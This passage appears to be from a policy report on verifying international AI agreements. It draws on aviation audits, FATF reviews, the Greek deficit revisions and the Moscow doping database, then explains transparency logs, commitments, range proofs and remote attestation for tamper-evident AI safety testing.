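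It is less clear that a state with a better score has safer flights. ICAO finds that there have been fewer fatal accidents since 1999 than there would have been if the best accident rate of the previous 25 years had continued, but it attributes part of the difference to better technology and other safety measures. The comparison also pools all states, so it can't show whether those with high scores have fewer crashes than those with low ones. A group of experts advising ICAO recommended revising the questions so that together they would reflect states' oversight capabilities (ICAO's *Report on the Evolution of the USOAP CMA*).

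The scores also change a lot between audits. In the ten years to 2024, ICAO could compare a state's latest audit with the previous one in 89 cases. The score rose in 50 of them, by an average of 20.8 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15.3. ICAO regards the overall gain of about 5 points as a sign that the audits work. But the average change, up or down, was about 18 points, so a government relying on a result from several years ago could be badly misled.

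In the invented state, an audit of this kind would be best at finding a weak or captured regulator. Auditors could ask how many of the regulator's staff can repeat Firm B's evaluation, and whether former employees of Firm C handle that company's files. They might also notice that nobody had visited Firm A for a year. But a well-run regulator could still score highly in the quarter when Firm A hid 8,000 chips.

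### Money laundering

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets rules against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of lessons from other fields for AI, lists it with ICAO among the bodies that set common standards and help states apply them consistently. The FATF relies on peer review more than ICAO does. Officials from other countries, such as prosecutors and bank supervisors, read the host state's laws and then spend about two weeks there interviewing officials and companies. Governments discuss the draft report and must agree on the final version.

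The assessors give two sets of ratings. The first covers technical compliance, meaning whether the country's laws and institutions meet the FATF's 40 recommendations. The second covers effectiveness, which the assessors judge by eleven outcomes, including whether supervisors make banks follow the rules and whether criminals lose their money. A country can therefore get the top rating for its law on suspicious payments and a low rating for how it uses the reports banks file.

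Rating laws and institutions separately from how well they work seems wise. In a 2022 review of its own results, the FATF found that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and institutions, up from 36% in 2012, but that many still struggled to act effectively. An AI body that rated only the invented state's laws would probably get a similarly flattering picture of its progress.

Effectiveness is also much harder to rate. In *Can the AML system be evaluated without better data?*, Levi, Reuter and Halliday (2018) concluded that the FATF's evaluations made little attempt to measure how well the rules achieved their purpose. Nobody knows how much money criminals launder, so assessors can't tell whether a rise in convictions means better policing or more crime. Assessors of an AI regulator would face a similar difficulty if it reported no serious incidents.

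The FATF may put countries with serious weaknesses on its "grey list" for increased monitoring. A listed country agrees to a plan with deadlines, and the FATF removes it from the list after assessors visit and confirm the reforms. Listing carries no fine, but banks elsewhere become more wary. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, estimated that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that listed countries were quicker to outlaw terrorist financing as the FATF required. Both results suggest that the list changes how banks and governments behave, but neither shows that the FATF lists the right countries.

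Politics could affect listing decisions, because the governments that make them may be allies or rivals of the country concerned. In 2021 India's foreign minister told members of his party that India's efforts had kept Pakistan on the grey list, and Pakistan called this proof that the process was political. The remark is weak proof, since a politician has reasons to exaggerate his influence and Pakistan did have serious gaps in its controls. Still, it gave an excuse to a state that wanted to reject a bad rating. An AI body whose assessors came from competing states would invite the same complaint.

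### The Greek deficit figures

EU governments must report their budget deficits to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, which relies on each country's own statisticians. In April 2009 Greece reported a deficit of 5.0% of GDP for 2008, and Eurostat accepted the figure. On 21 October, after a change of government, Greece raised that figure to 7.7% and its forecast for 2009 from 3.7% to 12.5%, according to the European Commission's *Report on Greek Government Deficit and Debt Statistics* (2010). The next day Eurostat published the Greek data with a formal reservation about their quality.

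By April 2010, Greece's reported deficit for 2009 had risen to 13.6%. An EU official told the news agency MNI (2010) that this figure did not yet reflect currency swaps that had helped conceal Greek debt. Eurostat withheld Greece's figures that October while checks continued, and in November it put the deficit at 15.4%, MNI reported.

False reporting explains only part of the rise from 3.7% to 15.4%. The 3.7% was a planned figure, and the economic crisis and election-year spending would have made it wrong even if Greece had reported honestly. The revision for 2008 is better evidence of bad reporting, because that year was already over when Greece reported the 5.0% figure.

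Eurostat had suspected the Greek data for years. It had found widespread misreporting in 2004, and since then it had visited ten times and published five reservations about the data. But its legal powers covered only the statistical office, while many of the problems were in the ministries and public bodies that supplied the data. The European Commission found that officials had passed on some figures by telephone, with no written record, and that the statistical office was not independent of the finance ministry. It also noted that "deliberate misreporting or fraud is not foreseen in the regulation."

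A total can easily hide this sort of error. The European Commission's *Methodological issues* (2010) describes transfers that the state budget's balance left out, although the recipients had counted them as revenue. Suppose a ministry pays €100 million to a public fund. If the fund records the income and the ministry omits the payment, the government's overall deficit looks €100 million smaller than it is. An auditor with both sets of books can find the error by comparing them.

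In July 2010, EU governments gave Eurostat the power to examine the accounts of central and local government bodies and social security funds when it finds significant problems. Before then, it was limited to what the national statistical office passed on. Since 2011, the EU has also been able to fine a eurozone country up to 0.2% of GDP for misrepresenting its deficit or debt, whether deliberately or through serious negligence. It fined Spain €18.9 million in 2015 over health spending in Valencia, and Austria €26.8 million in 2018 over the accounts of Salzburg. Greece avoided a fine because the power came too late, although the Commission opened an infringement procedure against it on 3 February 2010 (European Sources Online).

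The reforms did not protect everyone who reported honestly. Andreas Georgiou took charge of the Greek statistical office in 2010 and produced the 15.4% figure, which Eurostat accepted. Greek prosecutors accused him of inflating it, and in 2017 a court gave him a suspended sentence for sending it to Eurostat without his board's approval. An AI regulator that revealed 20,000 chips its government wanted to hide might also need protection from its country's courts.

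Before the reforms, Eurostat could question the Greek figure but couldn't work out the true one. An international AI body that receives only the total of 100,000 chips would be in much the same position. To correct the total, it would need the records behind it, such as the firms' purchase invoices and the regulator's inspection notes.

### The Moscow laboratory's database

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) relies on national agencies and approved laboratories to test athletes for banned drugs. In November 2015 it suspended its approval of the Moscow laboratory and declared Russia's anti-doping agency, RUSADA, in breach of its rules. The following year, the investigator Richard McLaren explained how the laboratory had protected Russian athletes. When a first test looked positive, a deputy sports minister learned the athlete's name and decided whether to "save" them. If he chose to, the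 laboratory stopped its analysis and reported the sample to WADA as negative.

In October 2017 WADA received a copy of the laboratory's internal database from a whistleblower. It covered samples from January 2012 to August 2015 and contained suspicious first results that the laboratory had never followed up or reported to WADA, according to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) ruling in *World Anti-Doping Agency v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency* (2020). The copy apparently came from Grigory Rodchenkov, the laboratory's former director, and a colleague, according to the Sports Integrity Initiative's *The trouble with Ostarine*. Rodchenkov had fallen out with the Russian authorities, which gave WADA a reason to be careful with the copy. WADA's investigators reconstructed the database and checked that it was authentic before sharing it with sports federations (WADA, 2017).

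WADA reinstated RUSADA in September 2018 on condition that WADA obtain the authentic database and the underlying test data by 31 December. That deadline was missed, but in January 2019 a WADA team entered the laboratory and copied more than 23 terabytes of data.

The investigators could now compare the two copies of the database. The copies matched in many respects, but hundreds of suspicious results in the whistleblower's copy had disappeared from the Moscow copy, according to a WADA statement that The Sports Integrity Initiative (2019) reproduced. WADA also said that someone had inserted messages to make it look as though Rodchenkov had run an extortion scheme.

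The comparison alone might not have settled the matter, since Russia could claim that the whistleblower had altered his copy. But the disks from Moscow themselves showed signs of tampering. WADA alleged that someone had changed the dates on files, erased backups and removed commands from the system's logs. The Russian authorities said that the laboratory's server had used three of the disks constantly, yet everything on each disk appeared to have been created on a single day (The Sports Integrity Initiative).

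WADA banned Russia from major competitions for four years in December 2019, and RUSADA disputed the decision. A year later, CAS ruled unanimously that RUSADA had failed to deliver authentic data, but it limited the penalties to two years, from 17 December 2020 to 16 December 2022 (CAS (2020)). It also rejected or weakened several of WADA's other requests. For example, it did not accept a blanket ban on Russian athletes that would exempt only those who could show that the data did not incriminate them (RUSADA (2021)).

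CAS held RUSADA responsible even though RUSADA had never controlled the database and WADA did not claim that it had altered anything. Russia's Investigative Committee, which answers to the president, had sealed off the laboratory. The panel agreed with WADA that the system would be "toothless" if a national agency could escape responsibility by blaming its government. If an AI agreement adopted the same principle, the invented state's regulator could not excuse a false declaration by saying that a ministry had changed it.

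But the tampering partly worked. Inside the Games reported that WADA's investigators warned the tampering could hamper up to 145 of the 298 cases against the athletes with the most suspicious samples. The whistleblower's copy listed results but apparently lacked the raw measurements behind them. It could therefore show that a result had disappeared, but did not always provide the evidence needed to punish an athlete.

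WADA was also lucky to have the copy. An international body for AI could arrange from the start for regulators to deposit a copy of their records abroad each quarter, or at least a cryptographic timestamp of their contents. Like the hash of a declaration, this would expose only changes made after the deposit.

### What would AI auditors audit against?

Auditors in all these fields have written rules to check against. ICAO has its treaty and technical standards, the FATF has its 40 recommendations, Eurostat applies common accounting rules, and WADA publishes a list of banned substances. AI has few such agreed standards. Trager and colleagues make their certification scheme conditional on sufficient international agreement about minimum standards, and propose that states design the organisation while they work out those standards. The auditing body could therefore exist before states have agreed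 what it should require.

An auditor might confirm, for instance, that the invented state's regulator had tested whether Firm B's model would help a user break into a computer network. But without a standard, the auditor couldn't say whether the test was hard enough or how much help was too much. Even without one, auditors could already check whether the regulator has the power to enter a data centre and keeps proper files, and what it did the last time a firm's figures looked wrong.

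Standards for AI would also have to change quickly, and states may struggle to keep up. ICAO gave states more than eight months to prepare for its latest protocol questions. Yet a third of its members have trouble updating their aviation laws or regulations in time when ICAO's rules change (ICAO). AI developers may release several new models in eight months.

Pressure from other countries would work better on some states than on others, too. Thailand needed landing rights and Pakistan needed foreign banks, but much of the world depends on American and Chinese AI, so governments might hesitate to restrict trade with the United States or China over a bad audit. Independent assessors could also be hard to find, because many of the experts work for the American or Chinese government or for the companies under review.

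## What can cryptographic records prove about a regulator's report?

If regulators deposited a cryptographic fingerprint of each record abroad, an international AI body wouldn't have to depend on a whistleblower's copy, as WADA had to. Internet companies already keep similar records to protect websites, and researchers have designed versions for nuclear treaties.

### From a firm's entry to an international log

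Suppose the invented state requires each AI firm to file an entry every quarter. Firm A writes down its name, the quarter and the figure of 60,000 chips, and signs the entry with its secret key. The regulator checks what it can and adds its own signature. It then computes the hash of the entry and sends the hash to the international body, which adds it to a log. The log is append-only, meaning its operator can add hashes at the end but can't change or remove old ones without readers finding out.

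The two signatures show that Firm A filed the figure and the regulator accepted it, so neither can deny its part if the figure turns out to be wrong. Investigators of the Greek deficit had no such record of the figures that officials had passed on by telephone.

Only the hash goes abroad, so the figure stays secret as long as nobody can guess what went into the hash. A bare figure would be easy to guess, because a computer can hash every whole number up to a million in about a second and find the one whose hash matches. Firm A therefore includes a long random number in its entry.

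Philippe, Glaser and Felten designed a similar record for nuclear treaties in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2019). Their design adds another random number, which the inspectors supply. If an entry contains a number that the international body first published on 1 July, and the entry's hash went into the log on 10 July, Firm A must have written the entry between those dates.

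### How readers can check the log

The international body could publish the hashes as a plain list, but a reader would then need the whole list to check one entry. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, makes the check much shorter. Suppose the log holds four entries, one from each firm and one in which the regulator states the total. Call their hashes a, b, c and t. The operator hashes them in pairs, then hashes the two results together:

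left = hash(a, b)

right = hash(c, t)

root = hash(left, right)

Changing one digit in Firm B's entry would change b, which would change "left" and therefore the root. The operator signs and publishes the root.

To check that its entry is in the log, Firm B asks the operator for a and "right". It already has b, so it can compute hash(a, b), combine the result with "right", and compare the answer with the published root. If they match, its entry is in the log. Firm B learns nothing about the other firms' figures, because it sees only hashes.

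A proof of inclusion needs one hash for each level of the tree. A log with 2^20 entries, or about a million, has 20 levels. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof is 20 × 32 = 640 bytes, roughly as much as a hundred words of plain text. Doubling the log adds only 32 bytes. Such small proofs matter little when a log covers three firms, but they would matter if it listed every chip by serial number.

Readers can also check that the operator has only added entries to the log. Suppose four more entries arrive the following quarter, and "next" is the hash that covers them. The new root is hash(old root, next). A government that kept the old root asks for "next", does the calculation and compares the result with the new root. If the operator had changed Firm B's entry from 30,000 chips to 20,000, the two would not match.

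The proof needs more hashes when the old log doesn't fill a neat half of the new one. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, gives an example in which a log grows from three entries to seven and the proof needs four hashes. Even for a million entries, it needs at most 21.

All of this assumes that nobody can find two different files with the same hash. For a good 256-bit hash, a brute-force search would take about 2^128 attempts, far more than any computer could make. But researchers can find faster attacks as a hash function ages, and they have produced two different PDF files with the same hash under SHA-1, an older standard. A state that could do this with the body's hash function could prepare two declarations and later reveal whichever suited it.

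States may also distrust a hash function that a rival designed. In *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, Perry (2025) combines an American hash function with a Russian one, so the record is secure as long as either function is. An AI body could do the same with American and Chinese standards.

### Certificate Transparency, the working model

Websites have depended on logs like this for years. When someone visits a bank's website, the site presents a certificate of its identity signed by an organisation called a certification authority. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certification authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), that attack led to Certificate Transparency, a system in which several independent organisations keep public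 logs of certificates.

A log that accepts a certificate returns a signed, dated receipt. If the certificate never appears in the log, the receipt is evidence against the log's operator. Many browsers reject a certificate unless it comes with receipts from at least two logs, so certificate authorities have a strong reason to submit everything they issue. An AI body would need a comparable rule, such as requiring member states to disregard any declaration without a receipt.

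Laurie and colleagues explain that the logs rely on interested parties, such as website owners, to look for certificates that shouldn't exist. A certificate's presence in a log doesn't show that it is genuine.

Owners sometimes don't check the logs for certificates issued in their name. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian certificate authority, Fina, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address that Cloudflare uses, without the company's permission. Fina said it had made a mistake during internal testing. The certificates were in the public logs, and Cloudflare runs both a log and a service that warns customers about such certificates. Yet it learned of them from outsiders in September 2025, more than eighteen months after the first was issued. Cloudflare admitted that its alerts didn't cover numeric addresses and that it had too many certificates to review by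 hand. It found no evidence that anyone had misused the ones Fina issued.

Cloudflare had reason to watch the logs, because a false certificate could have let someone impersonate it. Firm A would suffer no such harm if its entry understated its chips. An AI body therefore can't assume that firms will watch its log as carefully as website owners are supposed to watch certificate logs.

### Witnesses against a dishonest operator

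The international body could itself cheat, or an intruder could take over its computers. Whoever controlled the log could keep two versions, showing the host state one that lists 30,000 chips for Firm B and showing everyone else one that lists 20,000. Both versions would pass the checks for inclusion and growth, because each is a proper hash tree. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and say users must treat each log as a trusted third party.

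Independent witnesses reduce the need to trust the log's operator. A witness is a computer, run by someone other than the operator, that stores the last root it signed. When the operator publishes a new root, the witness checks a proof that the new log extends the old one, and signs only if the proof is valid. According to transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, one witness is enough to prove that a log has only grown. Catching an operator that shows different logs to different readers takes several witnesses, and readers must reject any root that too few witnesses have signed.

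Suppose ten member states each run a witness, and readers accept a log only if seven witnesses have signed it. Two conflicting logs would need fourteen signatures, so at least four witnesses would have to sign both. An honest witness would refuse to sign the second, so an operator with only three dishonest witnesses couldn't get both logs accepted. The log can also keep running if three witnesses are out of service. Rivalry between states makes collusion less likely, for example between an American witness and a Chinese one.

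There are few enough states that all of them could sign a statement as witnesses. In *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015) describe a prototype in which more than 8,000 witnesses signed a statement in about two seconds. They consider ordinary separate signatures practical for tens of witnesses, and perhaps for a few hundred, which would be enough for every country.

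Witnesses can prevent backdating too. If a ministry learned in September that a satellite had photographed Firm A's hidden hall, it might obtain the log operator's key and try to insert an entry for the hall dated June. But the witnesses would already have signed the June roots, which don't cover the new entry. They would also refuse to sign a new root whose date was far from the time on their own clocks. Syta and colleagues note that some error remains possible, so this method can rule out a false date of several days more easily than one of a few seconds.

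Real witness networks are still small. The network that transparency.dev describes has 15 devices held by trusted custodians, but its reputation depends on a single operator, a team at Google. An AI body would want witnesses whose operators answer to different governments. Those witnesses still wouldn't check whether Firm A had 60,000 chips, because they examine only how the log grows, not what its entries contain.

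### Adding up figures that nobody abroad can see

Hashes hide the firms' figures, but they also stop a foreign government from checking that the figures add up to 100,000. A Pedersen commitment, which Torben Pedersen described in 1991, makes this check possible. Like a hash, it fixes a secret number without revealing it, but multiplying several commitments together produces a commitment to the sum of their numbers.

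Everyone agrees on a large prime number p and two other public numbers, g and h. To commit to a figure m, a firm picks a random number r and computes

C = g^m × h^r (mod p)

where "mod p" again means the remainder after division by p. Multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents, so the product of the three firms' commitments is

g^(60,000 + 30,000 + 10,000) × h^R = g^100,000 × h^R (mod p)

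where R is the sum of the three random numbers. The firms tell the regulator their figures and random numbers. The regulator publishes the three commitments and then "opens" their product by announcing 100,000 and R. Any government can compute g^100,000 × h^R for itself and compare the result with the product. It learns the total but none of the three figures.

For an example with small numbers, let p = 23, g = 2 and h = 3, with chips counted in units of 10,000.

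| Firm | Figure | Random number | Calculation | Commitment (remainder) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 2^6 × 3^4 = 5,184 | 9 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 2^3 × 3^2 = 72 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 7 | 2^1 × 3^7 = 4,374 | 4 |

The commitments multiply to 9 × 3 × 4 = 108, which leaves a remainder of 16. The regulator announces a total of 10 and a combined random number of 13. A verifier computes 2^10 × 3^13 and also gets a remainder of 16, so the total is right. If the regulator had announced 9 units with the same random number, the remainder would have been 8.

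Numbers this small give no real protection. Firm A could later claim that its commitment stood for 50,000 chips, because 2^5 × 3^0 = 32 also leaves a remainder of 9. It can find this alternative because 3 is equivalent to a power of 2 here (2^8 = 256 leaves a remainder of 3). When p has hundreds of digits, nobody can work out which power of g gives h, unless they picked the power first and calculated h from it. A host state that had done so could open its commitments as any figures it liked. States should therefore derive g and h by a public method that leaves nobody free to choose them, such as hashing the text of the treaty.

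Secrecy also depends on how many firms there are. Firms A and B could pool their figures, subtract their combined 90,000 from the total and learn that Firm C has 10,000 chips. In a state with only two firms, each could work out the other's figure by subtracting its own from the total.

These cryptographic techniques may not be worth using for chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers declarations of who owns computing power less sensitive than declarations of how it is used, although similar techniques could protect both. Firms would probably care more about hiding how many operations they used for training, and commitments can be used to add up those figures in the same way.

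### Why firms must check their entries and prove a range

A foreign government that sees only commitments can't tell whether the regulator changed a firm's figure before publishing the commitments. Suppose Firm A filed 80,000 chips, which would make the national total 120,000. If the regulator replaces Firm A's commitment with one to 60,000 and opens the new total of 100,000, that total will still match the published commitments.

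Firm A is the only outsider that could notice, because it can compare the published commitment with the one it computed. Each firm therefore needs to be able to find its own entry in the log and to see the same log as everyone else. It also has to be willing to complain, and Firm A may not be.

The ministry could also leave every real entry unchanged and invent a Firm D with minus 20,000 chips. The sum is then 80,000 + 30,000 + 10,000 − 20,000 = 100,000. All three real firms find their entries intact, and nobody abroad can see that the number in Firm D's commitment is negative.

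A range proof prevents this trick. It is a zero-knowledge proof that a hidden figure lies between two limits, for example between 0 and 1,048,575. In one method, the firm writes the figure in binary, as 20 zeros and ones. It commits to each digit separately and proves that each commitment contains a 0 or a 1, without revealing which. The verifier then raises the digits' commitments to the powers 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, multiplies the results, and checks that the product equals the firm's original commitment. Twenty binary digits can't represent a negative number, so Firm D can't produce a valid proof.

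This part of the scheme is well tested. The cryptocurrency Monero has used Pedersen commitments with range proofs since 2017 to hide payment amounts while letting anyone check that nobody has created money from nothing.

### The five faults

Cryptographic records deal very unevenly with the five faults that could lie behind the invented state's declaration.

| Fault | What the records would expose | What they would miss |
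|---|---|---|
| Firm A hides 8,000 chips from the regulator | Who signed the false figure, once someone finds the chips | The chips |
| The regulator accepts Firm B's poor evaluation | When the regulator accepted it | The dangerous ability in the model |
| Firm C persuades the regulator to treat one training run as two small ones | Nothing, if small runs need no entry | The true size of the run |
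| A ministry removes 20,000 chips | A missing or altered entry, if the firm checks and complains | A figure that the ministry and the firm agreed in advance |
| An intruder changes Firm B's 30,000 to 20,000 | The change, at the next check | Secret files that the intruder only copied |

Neither a signature nor a log can show that the figure of 60,000 was true when Firm A filed it. A log also can't reveal a firm that has never filed, because a valid log with three firms looks the same whether or not a fourth exists.

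Perry faces the same difficulty with nuclear warheads. The proposed system would give each warhead a "passport", a chain of commitments that grows whenever someone moves, inspects or dismantles it. A zero-knowledge proof would show that each change complies with the treaty. But the system depends on accurate data, which would come from the databases that the United States and Russia already use to track their own warheads. Perry argues that both countries have strong reasons to keep these accurate, because losing track of a warhead is dangerous, and satellites or spies might expose a second, false database.

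This argument applies only partly to AI. Firm A needs an accurate inventory to repair its machines and calculate its taxes, so drawing its log entries from that inventory would make casual lying harder. But if a subsidiary rents the hidden hall, the subsidiary can keep its own accurate inventory and never connect it to the log.

Commitments are more useful when inspectors can test them. Harack and colleagues describe how a state can commit to a large set of data and let the verifier choose a very small part to open. Suppose the invented state commits to a list of 100,000 serial numbers and locations. Inspectors pick 300 entries at random, and the regulator opens them so the inspectors can visit the chips. If 1% of the entries are false, the inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99^300). The regulator can't correct the list after hearing which chips the inspectors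 want to see. As in a nuclear store, though, the sample can't include anything that isn't on the list.

The log also can't restore a lost file, because it holds only hashes. Suppose a regulator claims to have lost its inspection notes on Firm A. Other governments could show that it once had them, but not what they contained. WADA's investigators had a similar problem when the raw measurements were missing. If the international body wants to read the records later, someone outside the host state's control has to keep full copies, perhaps in encrypted form.

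### Asking about one particular place

An ordinary log can prove that an entry is present, but it can't provide a short proof that an entry is absent, because the missing entry could have been anywhere in the tree. Philippe and colleagues avoided this problem in their design for North Korea by giving every place on the map a fixed position in the tree.

The proposal divides North Korea into 151,200 grid squares, each about 1.9 km by 1.4 km. Each square has its own position in an 18-level hash tree, where North Korea commits either to a description of a nuclear site or to the statement that there is none. At the start of talks, it would hand over only the root hash. It could later reveal one square with 18 hashes, or 576 bytes, without revealing anything about the others.

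If the United States suspected a site, it would name the square, and North Korea would have to reveal what it had committed to for that square. If the declaration included the site, both sides could plan an inspection. If it didn't, North Korea would have to accept a special inspection to show that nothing forbidden was happening there. It couldn't add the site to the original declaration after learning of the suspicion. Syria amended its chemical declaration repeatedly, and a record like this would have made it clear that each amendment departed from Syria's first commitment.

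The scheme could help with Firm A's hidden hall, but only if someone first suspected the right place. If someone noticed the hall's power lines in a satellite photograph, for example, the host state would have to reveal whether it had declared a data centre in that square. In a city, the entry would need exact addresses, because one square could contain hundreds of buildings. The design's greatest attraction may be that the declaration doesn't give a rival a list of targets in advance. Iran says it fears that inspections would provide such a list.

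### Stolen keys and collusion

A valid signature shows that someone used a key, but not who used it. If a thief used the regulator's key to file a false declaration, the regulator would find an entry in the log that it had not made. Syta and colleagues argue that witnesses deter key theft even if they check very little, because a thief who wants their signatures has to show them the forgery.

A regulator could also falsely claim that its key was stolen to disown an embarrassing entry. The rules could require regulators to report stolen keys within days and to log every key change. Few people would then believe a claim of theft made two years later, just after inspectors had found Firm A's hall.

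The worst case for the scheme is a government that controls the regulator's key and can order Firm A to sign. Such a government can write a false but consistent history from the beginning. Every signature will be valid, and witnesses in ten countries will truthfully confirm that nobody has altered the record. Russia's Investigative Committee had that kind of power over the Moscow laboratory when it sealed the building. Where firms take orders from the state, a firm's signature adds little assurance to the regulator's.

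Firm C and its former colleagues at the regulator could do much the same without a ministry's help. Another signature from inside the host state wouldn't help much against either arrangement, but one from someone with different interests might. If a foreign manufacturer logged selling 68,000 chips to Firm A and its subsidiaries, the conflict with the declared 60,000 would be visible abroad, just as a discrepancy is visible when two countries report different amounts of uranium in the same shipment.

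The log would also make whistleblowers more useful. Suppose an employee leaks what appears to be the entry that Firm A originally filed, including its random number. Anyone can hash the leaked entry and look for the hash in the log. If it is there, the entry is authentic, even if the employee has a grudge against the firm.

### Working systems, trials and drafts

Certificate Transparency is a working system, but no international body runs such a log for AI. The AI proposals from 2025 and 2026 would mostly record what happens inside a company. *Right to History* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents, recording each of their actions in a hash tree. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) also proposes tamper-evident records for agents, while *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025) focuses on regulated industries.

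*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) describes receipts for the decisions that a company's software makes when it applies a policy to an AI system. It calls the result a local evidence mechanism. It also warns that logs can support the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires but can't satisfy that duty alone.

If a log stays inside the company, the company can replace the whole thing. Sending the log's root abroad every day would make the log much stronger evidence. In the Medicare portal case, OpenAI could then have shown Australia that nobody had edited its agent's June records before September. Australia would still have had to trust that the software recorded everything the agent did.

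The closest trial of the whole chain, from firm to regulator to international body, comes from nuclear safeguards. In March 2020 the Stimson Center, an American research institute, demonstrated a prototype called SLAFKA in Helsinki with Finland's nuclear regulator and the University of New South Wales (Stimson Center's *Blockchain Prototype for Safeguarding Nuclear Material Unveiled & Demonstrated* (2020)). SLAFKA is a shared ledger based on the Finnish regulator's accounting database. Its users are three fictional plant operators and three fictional regulators, one national, one regional and one global (Stimson Center's *SLAFKA Tutorial*). It tests whether such a ledger could handle the paperwork, which is much easier than finding out whether a real operator has lied.

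The warhead passport has also reached the prototype stage. Perry reports that a team demonstrated it to the US State Department in 2023.

*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) proposes a way to rely less on what firms write about themselves. The hardware that runs an AI computation would produce the commitments as it worked. The host state would later bring the underlying data to a neutral data centre that both sides oversee, where computers would check that the data matched the commitments and followed the agreed rules. Nobody has built this system, and doing so would take a few years of research and engineering.

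## How can a computer prove to a foreign verifier what it ran?

Harack's plan needs hardware that can produce trustworthy evidence of what it has run. Some chips already on sale can do part of this through remote attestation, in which a computer's hardware signs a statement about the software it is running and someone far away checks the signature. In 2026 Google used the technique to let outsiders, including a Singaporean government institute, test one of its models without handing the model over. But manufacturers designed this hardware for customers who distrust a cloud company, not for a foreign verifier who may have to distrust a whole state.

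### Remote attestation, step by step

Suppose Firm B says it has put its new model through an agreed safety test. The test contains 1,000 requests for help with breaking into computer networks, and the model gave useful help with 12 of them, a score of 1.2%. The national regulator lacks the skill to repeat the test, so it asks for evidence from the computer that ran it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how a computer can supply such evidence:

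1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each processor. The processor derives a secret signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
2. As the computer starts, it takes a hash of each layer of software before running it, from the most basic code up to the program that will run the test. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
3. The verifier sends a random number that it has never used before.
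4. The processor signs a reply that contains the measurements and the verifier's number.
5. The verifier uses the manufacturer's certificate to check that a genuine processor signed the reply. It then checks the random number and compares the measurements with the ones it expected.

Many systems combine the measurements into a chain:

new value = hash(old value, hash of the next layer)

If Firm B installs a doctored operating system, the layer below records the system's hash before it takes control. The doctored system can add further hashes, but it can't reproduce the value that the unaltered software would have produced.

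Without the random number, Firm B could record a valid reply in June, change the software in July, and send the June reply to anyone who asked. It might also keep one computer with the unchanged software to answer the verifier and run the test on another. To prevent this, the software creates a new public and private key when it starts, and the signed reply includes the public key. The evaluator encrypts its questions with that key, so only the computer that gave the reply can read them.

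A matching measurement means little unless the verifier knows what the software does. Trask and colleagues therefore recommend reproducible builds, in which developers publish source code that always compiles into exactly the same file, with the same hash. The United States and China could each compile the test software and compare the result with the measurement. One honest government that got a different hash could expose a substitution. But the chip maker keeps its lowest layers of code secret, so the verifier has to trust code it cannot inspect.

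### Keeping the model and the questions secret

Attestation identifies the software, but it doesn't stop the computer's owner from reading the memory while the test runs. To prevent this, the computer needs a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the owner should not be able to read or change. The processor encrypts everything this area holds in memory, using a key that it creates when the area starts and destroys when the area shuts down.

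The software inside must also protect the secrets. If it allowed remote logins, an administrator could change the program after the attestation, and the signed hash would still match the original. The operating system therefore has to run without remote logins, a keyboard or a screen. A programming mistake could still leave a way in, and the measurement would not reveal it, because it only identifies the program. For this reason, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) limits the claim to which software the computer launched.

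*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) turns these tools into a procedure for testing AI models. An auditor and a regulator agree on the test questions and the program that marks the answers. The auditor encrypts both and sends them to the protected area, and the firm does the same with its model. After the test, the hardware signs a statement that links the hash of the model, the hash of the test and the score. The statement goes into a public log, like those that record website certificates.

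In Firm B's case, the parties would see the following.

| Party | What it sees | What stays hidden from it |
|---|---|---|
| Firm B | Its model and the score | The test questions |
| The auditor | The test, the score and the model's hash | The model |
| The national regulator | The test, the score and the model's hash | The model |
| The owner of the computer | Encrypted data, and how long the test took | The model and the questions |
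| Foreign governments | The score, both hashes and the signature | The model and the questions |

The regulator knows the questions, so it could leak them to Firm B if the two were too close, and the firm could then train its model to answer them well. An international body or a foreign institute should probably write the questions instead and keep them from the host state, so that foreign governments can believe the score.

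The signature would stop a ministry from changing 1.2% to 0.2%, but it would not stop a firm from hiding its bad results. Trask and colleagues cite research finding that a leading laboratory tested 27 private versions of a model on a public ranking and published the best score. Firm B could do the same with attested tests, and every signature would be genuine. To prevent this, the rules would have to require firms to log each test before it begins.

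### What a protected test costs

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype and tested it with Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, or weights. The protected area ran on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud instead of AI chips. They gave the model 500 prompts from each of three tests, then ran the same tests on an unprotected AI chip. The speeds and costs below are based on tokens, which are words or parts of words.

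| | Protected area on an ordinary processor | Unprotected AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on a knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers on a safety test | 2.4% | 2.6% |

The protected test cost about 48 times as much per token. Schnabl and colleagues report an overhead of 21.7 times, but according to their own prices, that is the ratio for an ordinary processor without protection.

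Even a 48-fold overhead hardly matters for an occasional safety test. If a model of this size wrote 200 tokens in reply to each of Firm B's 1,000 requests, the protected test would take about 30 hours and cost less than $12, compared with about 15 minutes and 24 cents for the unprotected test.

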